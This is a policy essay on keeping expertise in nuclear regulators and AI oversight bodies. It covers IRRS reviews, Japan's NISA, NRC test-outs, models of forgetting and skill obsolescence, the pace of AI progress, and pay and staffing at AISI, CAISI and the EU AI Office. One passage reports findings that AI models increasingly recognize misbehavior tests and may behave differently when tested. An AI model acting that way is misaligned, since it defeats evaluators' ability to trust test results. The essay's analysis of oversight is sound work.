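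An IRRS mission is good at finding missing procedures, and it can add weight to complaints that the host's own staff have already made. When the Japanese regulator told the IRRS team that it had too few qualified people, the team formally recommended that it develop its training and its assessment of competence. The team was less able to judge how good the individual experts were, because IRRS teams do not examine experts one by one or redo their calculations.

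The host also invites the team, agrees on the scope and has months to prepare. In 2016 the scope excluded the work then under way at the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi plant. Counting the team's recommendations doesn't help in judging competence. The IAEA warns against comparing totals between countries, and a candid host may well receive more.

A country can also ignore the results. Japan's first IRRS mission, in 2007, was broadly favorable but suggested clarifying each safety body's responsibilities. No follow-up mission took place before the Fukushima accident, less than four years later.

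### Expertise at Japan's former regulator

At the time of the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan's main nuclear regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), a branch of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. NISA's career officials typically changed posts every two or three years, as they do across the Japanese government, so few had time to master reactor safety. Nobuaki Terasaka, who led NISA during the accident, was an economics graduate. He told a parliamentary commission that he had left a technically trained deputy in his place at the prime minister's office because he had no science background.

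In July 2012 that commission concluded that the regulators' lack of expertise had led to regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the companies it regulates. It wanted a strict "no-return rule" to stop the new regulator's staff from going back to ministries that promoted nuclear power. A separate government investigation committee's *Final Report on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations* (2012) called for the new regulator to keep first-rate people and deepen their specialized knowledge.

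Many of Japan's experts worked at the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), which the government set up in 2003 to inspect nuclear sites and analyze their safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Extra experts for Japanese regulator*. But NISA made the decisions, and its officials needed enough knowledge of their own to question the advice they received. IAEA's *SARCoN* page similarly describes competent staff as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a competent regulator.

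Japan's rules on power failures show how far its regulation had fallen behind. *Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* reports that a safety guide revised in 1977 covered blackouts of only about 30 minutes. In 1988, the United States began requiring plants to cope with longer ones. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the power was out for days. Ignorance probably doesn't fully explain the gap, since Japanese officials could read the American rules, and the parliamentary commission found that they had put off new requirements.

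The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced NISA in September 2012 and absorbed JNES on 1 March 2014. The Japan Times' *NRA adds 384 staff from defunct agency* (2014) reports that 384 people transferred, nearly all of JNES's staff of about 400. They increased the Nuclear Regulation Authority's staff by about 60%, to 1,025.

The merger improved matters by putting the analysts and the decision-makers in one organization. But in its self-assessment for the 2016 mission, the authority still reported too few qualified people, a shortage that headcount alone might have hidden. It wanted more expertise in severe accidents and extreme natural events. Part of the shortage came from the extra work of reviewing applications to restart reactors under new safety standards. The IAEA team also doubted that the authority could attract and keep enough staff, and suggested giving them more responsibility and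 a clear path to senior posts.

A follow-up team in 2020 found significant progress and stronger inspections, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The next mission ran from 26 January to 6 February 2026, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). On the day it began, the authority's inspectors entered Chubu Electric Power's headquarters to investigate fraudulent earthquake data the company had used in reactor screenings, according to The Star's *Japan’s nuclear watchdog starts probe of plant operator’s HQ over data fraud* (2026). Even excellent reviewers can reach the wrong answer if an applicant gives them false data, so a regulator also needs people who can check the original measurements.

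### Qualification boards and the NRC's test-outs

A qualification board examines one person at a time. Experienced staff question the candidate aloud, often about a case with no standard answer, before letting him or her work unsupervised. Because they can keep asking why, they are likely to notice someone who has memorized the procedures without understanding them. Boards work less well when the examiners reuse their questions or share the candidate's mistaken beliefs, or when a short-staffed office needs the candidate to pass. Including an examiner from elsewhere helps, and managers should be suspicious of a board that has not failed anyone in years.

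Written exams are cheaper but easier to cheat on, as the cheating by naval instructors at Charleston showed. The NRC now uses them to save time. By May 2026 its staff could skip any of 29 technical courses, and all eight mandatory refresher courses, by passing an exam. Jeff Griffis, a training manager at the NRC, said a two-hour exam could replace the 72-hour course in power plant engineering. Staff took nearly 7,000 refresher exams in fiscal year 2025 and saved about half an hour with each one they passed.

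These numbers are weak evidence of whether the NRC is keeping its skills. Twenty-nine is the number of courses that offer the option, not the number of people who have used it. The refreshers listed in the NRC's 2025 slides cover subjects such as privacy, record-keeping, cybersecurity and which investments employees may hold, so skipping them hardly affects anyone's ability to judge a reactor.

The time saved is also modest. The NRC puts the total at about 7,400 hours, or between three and four full-time jobs. Seven thousand half-hours account for 3,500 of those hours. If the other 3,900 came from technical courses, that would equal about 56 people skipping the power plant course.

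An engineer with ten years at a power plant probably misses little by skipping an introduction to power plants. The exams that replace the course draw random questions from the same bank as the full course, so anyone who passes has met the same written standard. A beginner with a good memory could miss more, because an instructor can explain past mistakes and correct misunderstandings that a two-hour exam doesn't cover. The NRC still requires a final oral board or practical exercise, which is a good safeguard if the examiners stay strict.

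Waivers are riskier because supervisors can excuse someone from a course based on documented skills or earlier experience, without an exam, and those who are short of inspectors have an obvious reason to be generous.

The NRC may have found a faster way to train resident inspectors. In a pilot program, trainees spent more time in plants, and mentors worked out what each of them still needed to learn. On average, they reached basic qualification 24% sooner, or about 1.7 months. In its slides, the agency describes them as already "as capable" as traditionally trained inspectors at full qualification, but it gives no measurements to support this. It could check fairly cheaply by giving both groups the same simulated plant fault a year later.

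### Surprise drills and predictions

An unannounced exercise tests whether people can still do what they once qualified to do. A regulator might telephone its duty team at three in the morning, read out instrument readings from a simulated reactor that has lost power, and ask how long it will be before the fuel is damaged. The call would also reveal whether the only person who can answer is away.

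Managers can spoil the test by leaking the date, putting their best people on duty or choosing a simulated accident that ends too soon. Someone outside the agency should pick the date and write the scenario.

Predictions made before an experiment test judgment more directly, because nobody can adjust the answer to fit the result. The weapons laboratories make such predictions for experiments that support their annual assessment. Regulators can take part in blind benchmarks, in which teams submit calculations before the organizers release the measurements.

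Suppose a team predicts 20 measurements and gives a range for each that it is 90% sure will contain the result. About 18 results should fall inside the ranges. If only 12 do, the team is almost certainly overconfident, because a team whose 90% ranges were accurate would do that badly less than once in 2,000 attempts, assuming the errors are independent. A team could also get all 20 right by making its ranges uselessly wide, so the organizers have to compare the widths of different teams' ranges. They should also keep the original predictions, in case a team later reports only its successes.

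This works well for physicists and people who run computer models. It is harder to use with inspectors, whose judgments can seldom be checked against a measurement.

### Warning signs

None of these signs proves that an organization has lost its skills, but each is a good reason to test them.

| Warning sign | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount recovers but qualified staff remain scarce | Japan's new regulator absorbed 384 experts in 2014 and still reported a shortage in 2016 | Report the number of people qualified for each task |
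| Managers cannot list who is qualified | The NRC Office of the Inspector General found scattered records and informal tracking | Keep one register and test a sample of the people on it |
| Officials move on before they master the job | NISA's career officials changed posts every two or three years | Create specialist careers that lead to senior posts |
| An outside review has no follow-up | Japan's 2007 IRRS mission | Agree the date of a return visit before the reviewers leave |
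| Safety rules fall behind those of other countries | Japan's guide considered only 30-minute blackouts | Explain each difference in writing and ask foreign experts to comment |
| Written exam results are always good | Naval instructors shared answers for at least seven years | Add oral questions, surprise drills and outside examiners |
| Experiments keep contradicting predictions | Livermore's simulations of laser fusion were too optimistic | State wider uncertainties until someone finds the cause |

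## Why a fast-changing technology limits the nuclear precedent

A specialist may fail a competence check because she has forgotten a skill the job still needs or because the technology has changed and her skills are out of date. The result does not distinguish between the two. An organization can address forgetting with practice or by bringing back a retired expert for a few weeks. These remedies do little for outdated skills, because practice only reinforces them and the retired expert may know nothing newer.

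Nuclear institutions developed most of their retention methods to prevent forgetting. An AI custodian would also need to keep its knowledge from becoming outdated. Economists have measured both kinds of loss in other industries.

### Forgetting at an aircraft factory

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 airliners in California between 1970 and 1984. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, obtained the labor hours for 238 of them. At first the hours per plane fell as workers gained experience, and the 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then began to rise, even though the factory kept building planes.

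Economists usually assume that the labor needed for each plane depends on how many the factory has built in total. That assumption fits the first 112 planes well and the rest badly. Benkard's model also accounts for forgetting. Each month's experience equals a fixed fraction of the previous month's, which he estimated at 0.96, plus the number of planes finished that month. Over twelve months, this leaves about 61%, so Lockheed lost about 39% of its experience every year and had to build planes to replace it. Output ranged from 4 to 42 planes a year, and in slow years the factory lost experience faster than it gained it. Allowing for forgetting cut the model's unexplained variation by more than three-quarters.

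Benkard tested several other explanations for the rise in labor hours. Workers went on strike in late 1977, but Lockheed was building few planes at the time, and labor hours peaked again more than two years later. Economies of scale and the cost of expanding quickly did not explain the rise either.

Benkard's data cannot show how much of the loss came from people leaving and how much from individuals losing skills they didn't practice. The union contract probably increased the loss, because senior workers could take junior workers' jobs during layoffs, and a single opening could move as many as ten people into posts they had to learn. An organization with low turnover should forget more slowly, so the 39% figure is not an estimate for a weapons laboratory. Benkard noted that researchers had documented this kind of forgetting in only three industries, all labor-intensive and with fairly high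 turnover.

The L-1011 also shows how a change in the product can reduce the value of experience. In 1978 Lockheed began making a version with a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors. Only about 70% of experience carried over between versions, so the first of the new planes took about 25% more labor than another of the old type would have. The extra labor was needed because some of what the workers knew did not apply to the new version, not because they had forgotten anything. That knowledge was not quite obsolete, because Lockheed went on making the older version too.

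### Skills that employers stop asking for

*Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) studies skill obsolescence using 22.7 million online job ads from 2007 and 2019. It compares ads for the same occupation, at the same employer, in the same city. It counts a skill as new if it was absent in 2007 or became 20 times as common by 2019, and as obsolete if it disappeared or became at most a fifth as common.

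About 29% of the 2019 ads asked for at least one new skill. In computing and mathematics the share was 47%, and about 16% of the 2007 ads in those fields had asked for a skill that was obsolete by 2019. In computing and engineering, around 41% of ads asked for a new skill, both for beginners and for people with 12 years' experience, but in other occupations the share fell from 29% for beginners to 24% for jobs requiring four or more years of experience.

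Deming and Noray also calculated a rate of skill change for each occupation. For every skill, they took the absolute difference between the shares of ads that listed it in the two years, and added up the differences. An occupation would score 3, which is about average, if three skills went from appearing in no ads to appearing in all of them. The average score across the jobs that young graduates take was 4.06 for computer science, 3.52 for engineering and 2.62 for a category that combines nuclear, industrial radiology and biological technologies.

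This is only weak evidence that nuclear expertise lasts longer. The nuclear category mixes several fields and probably contains more technicians than reactor physicists. Nuclear regulators also hire many engineers, whose jobs change faster than average.

Their model of a career shows why the rate of change matters. A worker's productivity in year *t* is proportional to (H + (t − 1)g) × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1), where H is what she learned in school, g is what she learns each year on the job, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. If H is 10 and g is 1, she has learned 20 units in total after ten years. If 2% of tasks change each year, about 16 of those units are still useful, so she is much more productive than when she started. If 10% change, only about 7 units are still useful, and she is less productive than when she started.

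Earnings fit this pattern. Graduates in computer science and engineering earned about 45% more than most other graduates early in their careers, but 33% more by age 50. The share of them working in computing or engineering jobs also fell, from 59% at age 26 to 41% at age 50.

Job ads are an imperfect measure of obsolescence. Employers may stop listing a skill because every applicant has it, and about a third of the change came from requirements for particular software. Workers can also replace obsolete skills with new ones. Deming and Noray cite research by Horton and Tambe on Adobe Flash, a tool for animated web pages that Apple stopped supporting. Demand for Flash skills collapsed quickly, but programmers' pay did not suffer, because they soon learned other skills.

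### When higher turnover helps

A simple model shows how forgetting and obsolescence have opposing effects. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured its inputs for nuclear or AI staff.

Suppose an organization replaces everyone who leaves, so its headcount stays constant. Staff leave at a rate *a* per year. Recruits arrive with up-to-date knowledge, which loses its value at a rate *d* per year, and they are useful only after *T* years. Effective knowledge is 1 if everyone is qualified and fully up to date. In the long run it equals:

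a/(a + d) × e^(−(a + d)T)

The second part of the formula splits in two, which leaves three factors to multiply:

- e^(−aT) is the share of staff who have been there long enough to qualify.
- e^(−dT) is the share of a recruit's original knowledge that is still useful on the day she qualifies.
- a/(a + d) is the average share of that remainder still useful among all qualified staff, some of whom joined long ago.

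The table uses a qualification time of two years. Annual leaving rates of 0.06 and 0.30 correspond to average stays of about 17 years and a little over 3 years.

| Decay rate (d) | Leaving rate (a) | Staff who have qualified | Knowledge left on qualifying | Average share left after that | Effective knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
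| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

With a decay rate of 0.02, knowledge takes about 35 years to lose half its value. New recruits know little that the veterans don't, so higher turnover mainly fills the organization with trainees. With a decay rate of 0.5, knowledge loses half its value in 17 months. Higher turnover still produces just as many trainees, but most veterans are so out of date that the benefit of replacing them outweighs the drawback of having more trainees. For these two leaving rates, higher turnover switches from harmful to helpful at a decay rate of about 0.055, a half-life of nearly 13 years. Low turnover can therefore stop being an advantage even in a field that changes far more slowly than the 0.5 example.

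Both results at the faster decay rate are very poor. Recruits lose 63% of the value of what they brought before they work unsupervised, and hiring more of them does not change that. The best leaving rate at this decay rate is about 0.31, which also gives a result of 0.08. Cutting the time to qualify to six months would help much more, raising the result at the higher leaving rate to 0.25.

The model leaves out everything people learn after they join. Continuous relearning has roughly the same effect as lowering the decay rate. If staff keep up with half of the changes, the decay rate falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and effective knowledge at low turnover rises from 0.03 to 0.10, which is already higher than at high turnover without relearning. If they keep up with nine-tenths of the changes, effective knowledge at low turnover reaches 0.44, and raising turnover makes almost no difference.

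Lockheed shows that an organization can cope with rapid loss of knowledge. A decay rate of 0.5 means losing 39% of knowledge in a year, which happens to match Benkard's estimate for Lockheed. The factory still became much more efficient over its first five years because its workers kept learning from new planes.

### How fast AI is changing

A decay rate of 0.5 for AI oversight is a guess, but researchers measure how fast AI systems improve. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, records how long human experts take to do a set of tasks and finds the longest ones that AI models can complete reliably. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reported in April that the length of these tasks had been doubling about every seven months, and more recently every three to four. Over the two years a recruit might spend qualifying, the length would increase 11-fold if it doubled every seven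 months, or 64-fold if it doubled every four.

METR has since had to extend its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress was weaker where success is hard to check automatically. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), warned that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

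Progress has sped up at Anthropic, a leading AI company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's study from inside the company, found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before, on the company's version of a broad capability index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI systems doing AI research were probably causing most of the continuing acceleration.

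The people who oversee AI may have to follow research that moves faster than humans could manage alone. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that doubling the overall rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity, because progress also depends on computing power. Cotra estimates that it takes about a tenfold increase in productivity, but calls this figure very uncertain. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which includes progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

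OpenAI, a competitor, published data that suggest an even sharper change. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's pretraining loss results for models going back to 2022. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before later training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

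That jump may exaggerate how much research has sped up. On the forum LessWrong, gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of improvements at once. Broader capability indexes show no matching break in their trends. METR's tentative explanation, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they turn extra output into better results. But the case for some acceleration does not depend on OpenAI's data, because Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of it in April on three of four measures.

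None of these figures measures how fast an overseer's knowledge goes out of date, because a model can become far more capable while the methods for testing it still work. METR's studies of software developers give a more direct example. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reported that experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. By February 2026, METR (2026) had new data suggesting that recent models speed developers up, and it was questioning its own trial method. An official who relied on the 2025 result would have been giving bad advice within months.

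### Who can see the most advanced systems

Governments own the most advanced nuclear weapons and naval reactors. Los Alamos scientists can examine the warheads they assess, and Naval Reactors can take apart a used core. The government that keeps the secrets of these weapons and reactors also trains the next generation of experts.

AI companies have the most advanced systems and decide what outsiders see. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for its assessment but kept the right to redact any nonpublic information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers when a conclusion depended on redacted evidence.

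Redaction makes it hard to pass knowledge on to successors, a problem that nuclear laboratories mostly avoid. The METR researchers who saw the evidence could presumably write down what they learned, but they cannot put it in a public archive for other custodians. Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the unredacted assessment and had to reason from the public version. This knowledge is as hard for outsiders to get as tacit knowledge, even though its holders could easily explain it.

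Competition discourages sharing even when companies see a public benefit. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss data would show its competitors where it stood, though he thought shared safety measures justified doing so. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that AI companies rarely publish such data.

The contrast is weaker for civil nuclear power, where companies also know their designs better than the regulator does. But an applicant that withholds necessary information does not get a license. A law giving an AI custodian similar leverage would reduce this difference, but the custodian's staff would still need to understand what they were shown.

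### Whether the thing being studied stays the same

Nuclear experts can study the same object for a whole career. Livermore scientists worked for decades on a discrepancy in their simulations of old nuclear tests, and the test data were just as relevant when they solved it. An AI specialist has much less time with each system. OpenAI's loss data cover 13 models in about four years, roughly one every four months.

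Unlike a warhead, an AI model can also behave differently when it is being tested. In a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor describe using AI agents to examine 19 tests for misbehavior and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. This doesn't prove the models behaved better on the misbehavior tests, but it gives a custodian good reason to doubt a reassuring result.

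Rapid change also reduces the value of an archive. The weapons laboratories still check their simulations against tests from before 1992. But if a custodian reuses a ten-year-old test for misbehavior, a good result might show only that the model recognized the test. The old results would still be useful as history, but they would be a poor basis for comparison.

Nuclear regulators have experience with people who act differently for inspectors. The *Hampton*'s crew falsified reactor logs, and Chubu Electric Power submitted fraudulent earthquake data. Surprise visits and checks of original measurements help catch this. Both could be useful for AI, but they would be harder to apply to a system that can look for signs of a test in every task it receives.

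### Nuclear work changes too

Nuclear expertise changes over time. Digital controls and advanced reactor designs require skills that many older engineers never learned. Weapons scientists had to change their methods when testing ended, and someone who in 1992 knew only how to prepare a Nevada test would have needed a lot of retraining.

The main difference is that new nuclear knowledge usually adds to the old without replacing it, as when a plant owner installs digital controls in an old reactor. Changes also come slowly enough for training to keep up. New warheads are so rare that even a designer who takes ten years to become fully productive can expect to use the skills learned in that time.

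Some parts of AI oversight change slowly as well. METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report from February did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and poor framing. A good survey researcher could have made those criticisms forty years ago. METR (2026) also points out that most tests of whether AI can improve training algorithms have no human baseline, or only a short one, and often use problems unlike those at leading companies. Someone trained in long-established experimental methods can see the need for a baseline, but only someone familiar with current research can tell whether the problems are realistic.

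Pretraining loss is another example of continuity. The idea behind it comes from information theory, which dates from the 1940s, and OpenAI could apply the same measure to every model since 2022. A newer, more specialized test might have needed replacing several times.

Incident investigation skills should also last. An investigator of an AI accident would examine logs instead of valves, but would still need to preserve evidence, interview witnesses separately and test rival explanations. Security principles should last too, such as giving people only the access they need and checking that a supposedly isolated machine is isolated, although the software tools for applying them change much sooner.

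### Which of a custodian's skills would last

The lifetimes below are rough judgments, not measurements. They assume that AI keeps changing at something like its 2026 pace.

| Skill | Likely useful lifetime | Greater danger | How to preserve or renew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics and experimental design | Decades | Forgetting | Courses, textbooks, supervised studies |
| Incident investigation | Decades | Forgetting, because serious cases may be rare | Case files, exercises, work beside an experienced investigator |
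| Principles of security | Decades | Forgetting | Drills and outside attempts to break in |
| Judging a company's safety case | 5 to 10 years | Both | Joint reviews by senior and junior staff |
| Knowledge of how companies train models | 1 to 3 years | Obsolescence | Regular access to current research |
| Designing tests for advanced models | 1 to 2 years | Obsolescence | Building new tests and retiring old ones |
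| Knowing one model's habits and weaknesses | Months | Obsolescence | Direct work with each new model |

Nuclear retention methods suit the skills at the top of the table. A custodian could reasonably spend years training an investigator, and a recorded interview with her might still be useful after she retired. An equally careful interview about testing a 2026 model might teach a successor in 2030 how the tester reasoned, but probably not which tests to run.

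The mixture also makes it harder to choose a turnover rate. Suppose half of a custodian's knowledge decays at a rate of 0.02 and half at 0.5, as in the earlier model. If the two halves add up, low turnover gives 0.34 and high turnover 0.29, so low turnover is still better. High turnover is better only when more than about 78% of the knowledge is short-lived.

Adding the two results is probably too generous, because good statistics cannot make up for ignorance of current models. If a judgment needs both kinds of knowledge, multiplying the results makes more sense. High turnover then scores higher, at 0.04 against 0.02. Keeping the statisticians and investigators for a long time while replacing the model specialists more often would raise the score only to 0.05. If the specialists instead stayed and kept up with nine-tenths of the changes in their field, the score would be 0.28.

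## How AI oversight bodies could hire, pay and stay current

An AI oversight body benefits most from specialists who stay for years and keep up with their field, but those are also the people AI companies most want to hire. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Union's AI Office already compete with the companies for them. All three are too new to face a wave of retirements, so nearly all the staff they lose leave in mid-career.

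### Staff, money and turnover at three oversight bodies

AISI is the largest of the three. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts its staff in August 2025 at about 250, some 90 of them technical. The AI Security Institute's June 2026 recruitment notice, *Director AISI*, lists about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. If the two counts cover the same groups, AISI shrank by a fifth in ten months while its technical staff grew slightly. AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year and has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promised it another £120 million in October, without saying over how many years.

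The AI Security Institute (AISI) has changed leaders often. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, had replaced Oliver Ilott. By the end of November 2026 the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute now lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. Some of the people who changed jobs remain available to the institute. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he would stay on as an adviser. There seems to be no public attrition rate for AISI, so it is hard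 to say whether other staff turn over as quickly as its leaders.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the US Commerce Department, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The think tank IFP counted about $15 million for fiscal year 2026 because it included part of a temporary loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that a technical post costs about $350,000 a year with overheads. At that rate, the entire $10 million budget would pay for 28 specialists.

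In April 2026 the government hired a director for the center and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The center still had no permanent head in November, had stopped publishing its research, and was losing staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. The move might give them more influence, but because the center is so small, it could also lose a large share of its institutional knowledge.

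The most recent detailed figures for the EU AI Office date from autumn 2025. The office then had more than 125 staff and €46.5 million in funding, and planned to hire 35 more people by the end of the year. It had not yet found a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024. At least two of its staff had moved to AISI during 2025. In June 2026, Grimm's *Getting frontier access* still described rigid pay scales and hiring that took months.

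### What it would cost to close half of the pay gap

| Employer | Pay | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, advertised posts | about $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax to pay | 2025 |
| AISI, technical staff | £65,000 to £145,000 | September 2026 |
| US government, top of the general pay scale | $195,200 | 2025 |
| US government, absolute limit for most staff, with bonuses | $250,600 | 2025 |
| AI companies, median software engineer | over $500,000 | Undated, cited in 2026 |
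| Leading AI companies, technical staff | often $1 million or more | Autumn 2025 |

The AISI range comes from the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement for researchers who try to defeat AI companies' safeguards. The American limits and the company median come from the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, which took the median from the pay website Levels.fyi. Transformer reported the seven-figure packages.

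Closing half the gap between its current pay and $500,000 for 100 specialists would cost AISI about $17.6 million. Its middle technical grade pays about £110,000, or $148,500 at $1.35 to the pound, which leaves a gap of $351,500. Half of that is about $176,000 a person. The same calculation for CAISI starts from the top of the general pay scale, and for the AI Office from the middle of its advertised range.

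| Body | Present pay | Gap | Cost of closing half, for 100 people | Share of the body's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | $148,500 | $351,500 | $17.6 million | 20% |
| EU AI Office | $87,500 | $412,500 | $20.6 million | 38% |
| CAISSI | $195,200 | $304,800 | $15.2 million | 152% |

AISI could pay for this by giving up other work. CAISSI could not afford even the 100 people, who would cost $35 million a year before any raise. The AI Office's percentage is based on the assumption that €46.5 million is an annual budget, and it somewhat overstates the gap because EU staff keep more of their pay.

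The choice of benchmark salary affects the estimate more than these refinements do. London salaries may well be lower than the American median, which would make AISI's pay gap smaller. If the people AISI most wants could earn $1 million, closing half the gap would take almost half its budget.

Raising everyone's pay is also an inefficient way to keep a few people. An across-the-board raise at AISI would cost about £13 million a year. If it cut departures from 30 a year to 20, each departure avoided would cost £1.3 million, because most of the money would go to people who were staying anyway or who left despite the raise. A custodian would do better to save large payments for the few posts where a departure would do serious damage.

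AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff at its current pay rates, so pay is not the only thing candidates consider. This hiring record is weaker evidence that AISI can keep its staff.

### Nine options and three problems

An AI oversight body can have too few staff, outdated expertise or too little knowledge of its own past work. Several of the usual proposals help with one of these problems but make another worse.

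| Option | Too few people | Stale knowledge | Lost memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special pay scales | Helps | Little effect | Helps, if people stay longer |
| Fast hiring, open nationality rules | Helps | Helps a little | Little effect |
| Contractor-run laboratory | Helps | Little effect | Helps |
| Fees on developers | Helps indirectly | Little effect | Helps, by steadying the budget |
| Fellowships | Helps after a delay | Helps a little | Little effect |
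| Short terms | Helps | Helps | Makes it worse |
| Secondments | Helps briefly | Helps | Makes it worse |
| Research with computing power and early model access | Helps recruitment | Helps most | Helps, if people stay longer |
| Outside evaluators | Helps | Helps | Moves the memory outside |

### Ways to get more people

**Special pay scales.** The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff an ordinary civil service salary plus a "technical allowance". Its *Delivery Manager* listing offered £58,040 to £64,995 for a non-technical post in London. A researcher in the middle technical grade has a base salary in the same range, £61,620, but the allowance brings the total to between £105,000 and £115,000. The allowance is fairly cheap for the government because its 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base salary.

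Special pay scales tend to fall behind when nobody updates them. An earlier AISI advertisement, copied in JobLeads' *Research Engineer*, gives the same totals for the top three grades. Base salaries have risen since then, but AISI cut the allowances by the same amount, so its researchers gained only a larger pension. In the United States, IFP notes that the center could use special scientific posts to pay senior researchers above the general scale. The personnel office can also approve "critical position pay" above the normal federal limit. But managers may leave such exceptions unused, as the nuclear regulator did with powers under the ADVANCE Act.

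British law normally requires open competition for civil service jobs. In 2024 AISI told the Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule, that AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution, "Class Approvals". The commission approves a type of post in advance, with conditions such as several technical and behavioral interviews. AISI can then appoint people without a separate request for each one, provided it reports the appointments. The commission started with a small number of hires, expanded the pilot as AISI's reporting improved, and has since let other organizations use the method.

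This costs very little, and the main danger is favoritism, which the interviews and published lists of senior appointments should limit. AISI still hires more slowly than a company, and applicants to its red team can face six stages, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leaders.

AISI can also hire almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor visas, whereas the AI Office can hire only EU citizens and faces political pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Open rules give AISI more candidates, but security vetting reduces the benefit. The usual British clearances require at least two years of recent residence, and the highest requires about ten. Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser interviewed in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, said these rules can stop experts from sharing their knowledge in classified settings.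 A new arrival who finds a dangerous capability in a model might therefore be excluded from classified discussions about it.

An AI oversight body could have a contractor run a laboratory and employ its staff, as at the American weapons laboratories. The contractor could pay market rates, keep hiring through a federal freeze, and offer careers long enough to preserve institutional memory.

This would probably be the most expensive option, because the government would pay for the contractor's management and still need its own experts to question the results. Choosing a contractor would also be awkward, because many organizations that know enough about advanced AI either build it or take money from companies that do. Germany has a more modest precedent in SPRIND, its agency for radical innovation, which has freer hiring and financing rules under its own law. Grimm recommends the same for the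 AI security institute that Germany announced in June 2026. This would avoid a second layer of management but require an act of parliament.

**Fees on developers.** Nuclear regulators recover much of their cost from the companies they regulate, and a custodian could do the same with a levy on developers of the most advanced models. The levy would be small for those companies. IFP thinks the American center needs $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it. Grimm's figures imply that Anthropic alone has annual revenue of about $50 billion, so $84 million would be less than 0.2% of its revenue.

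A levy on AI companies would not recruit anyone by itself, but it could protect salaries from yearly budget fights. Companies might demand influence in return, or the oversight body might hesitate to restrict a company whose fees it needed. A compulsory levy at a rate set in law would reduce both risks. Voluntary support is harder to defend. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, which could presumably decline to renew them. That lab is not a regulator, but AISI would find it difficult to depend on the same kind of gift.

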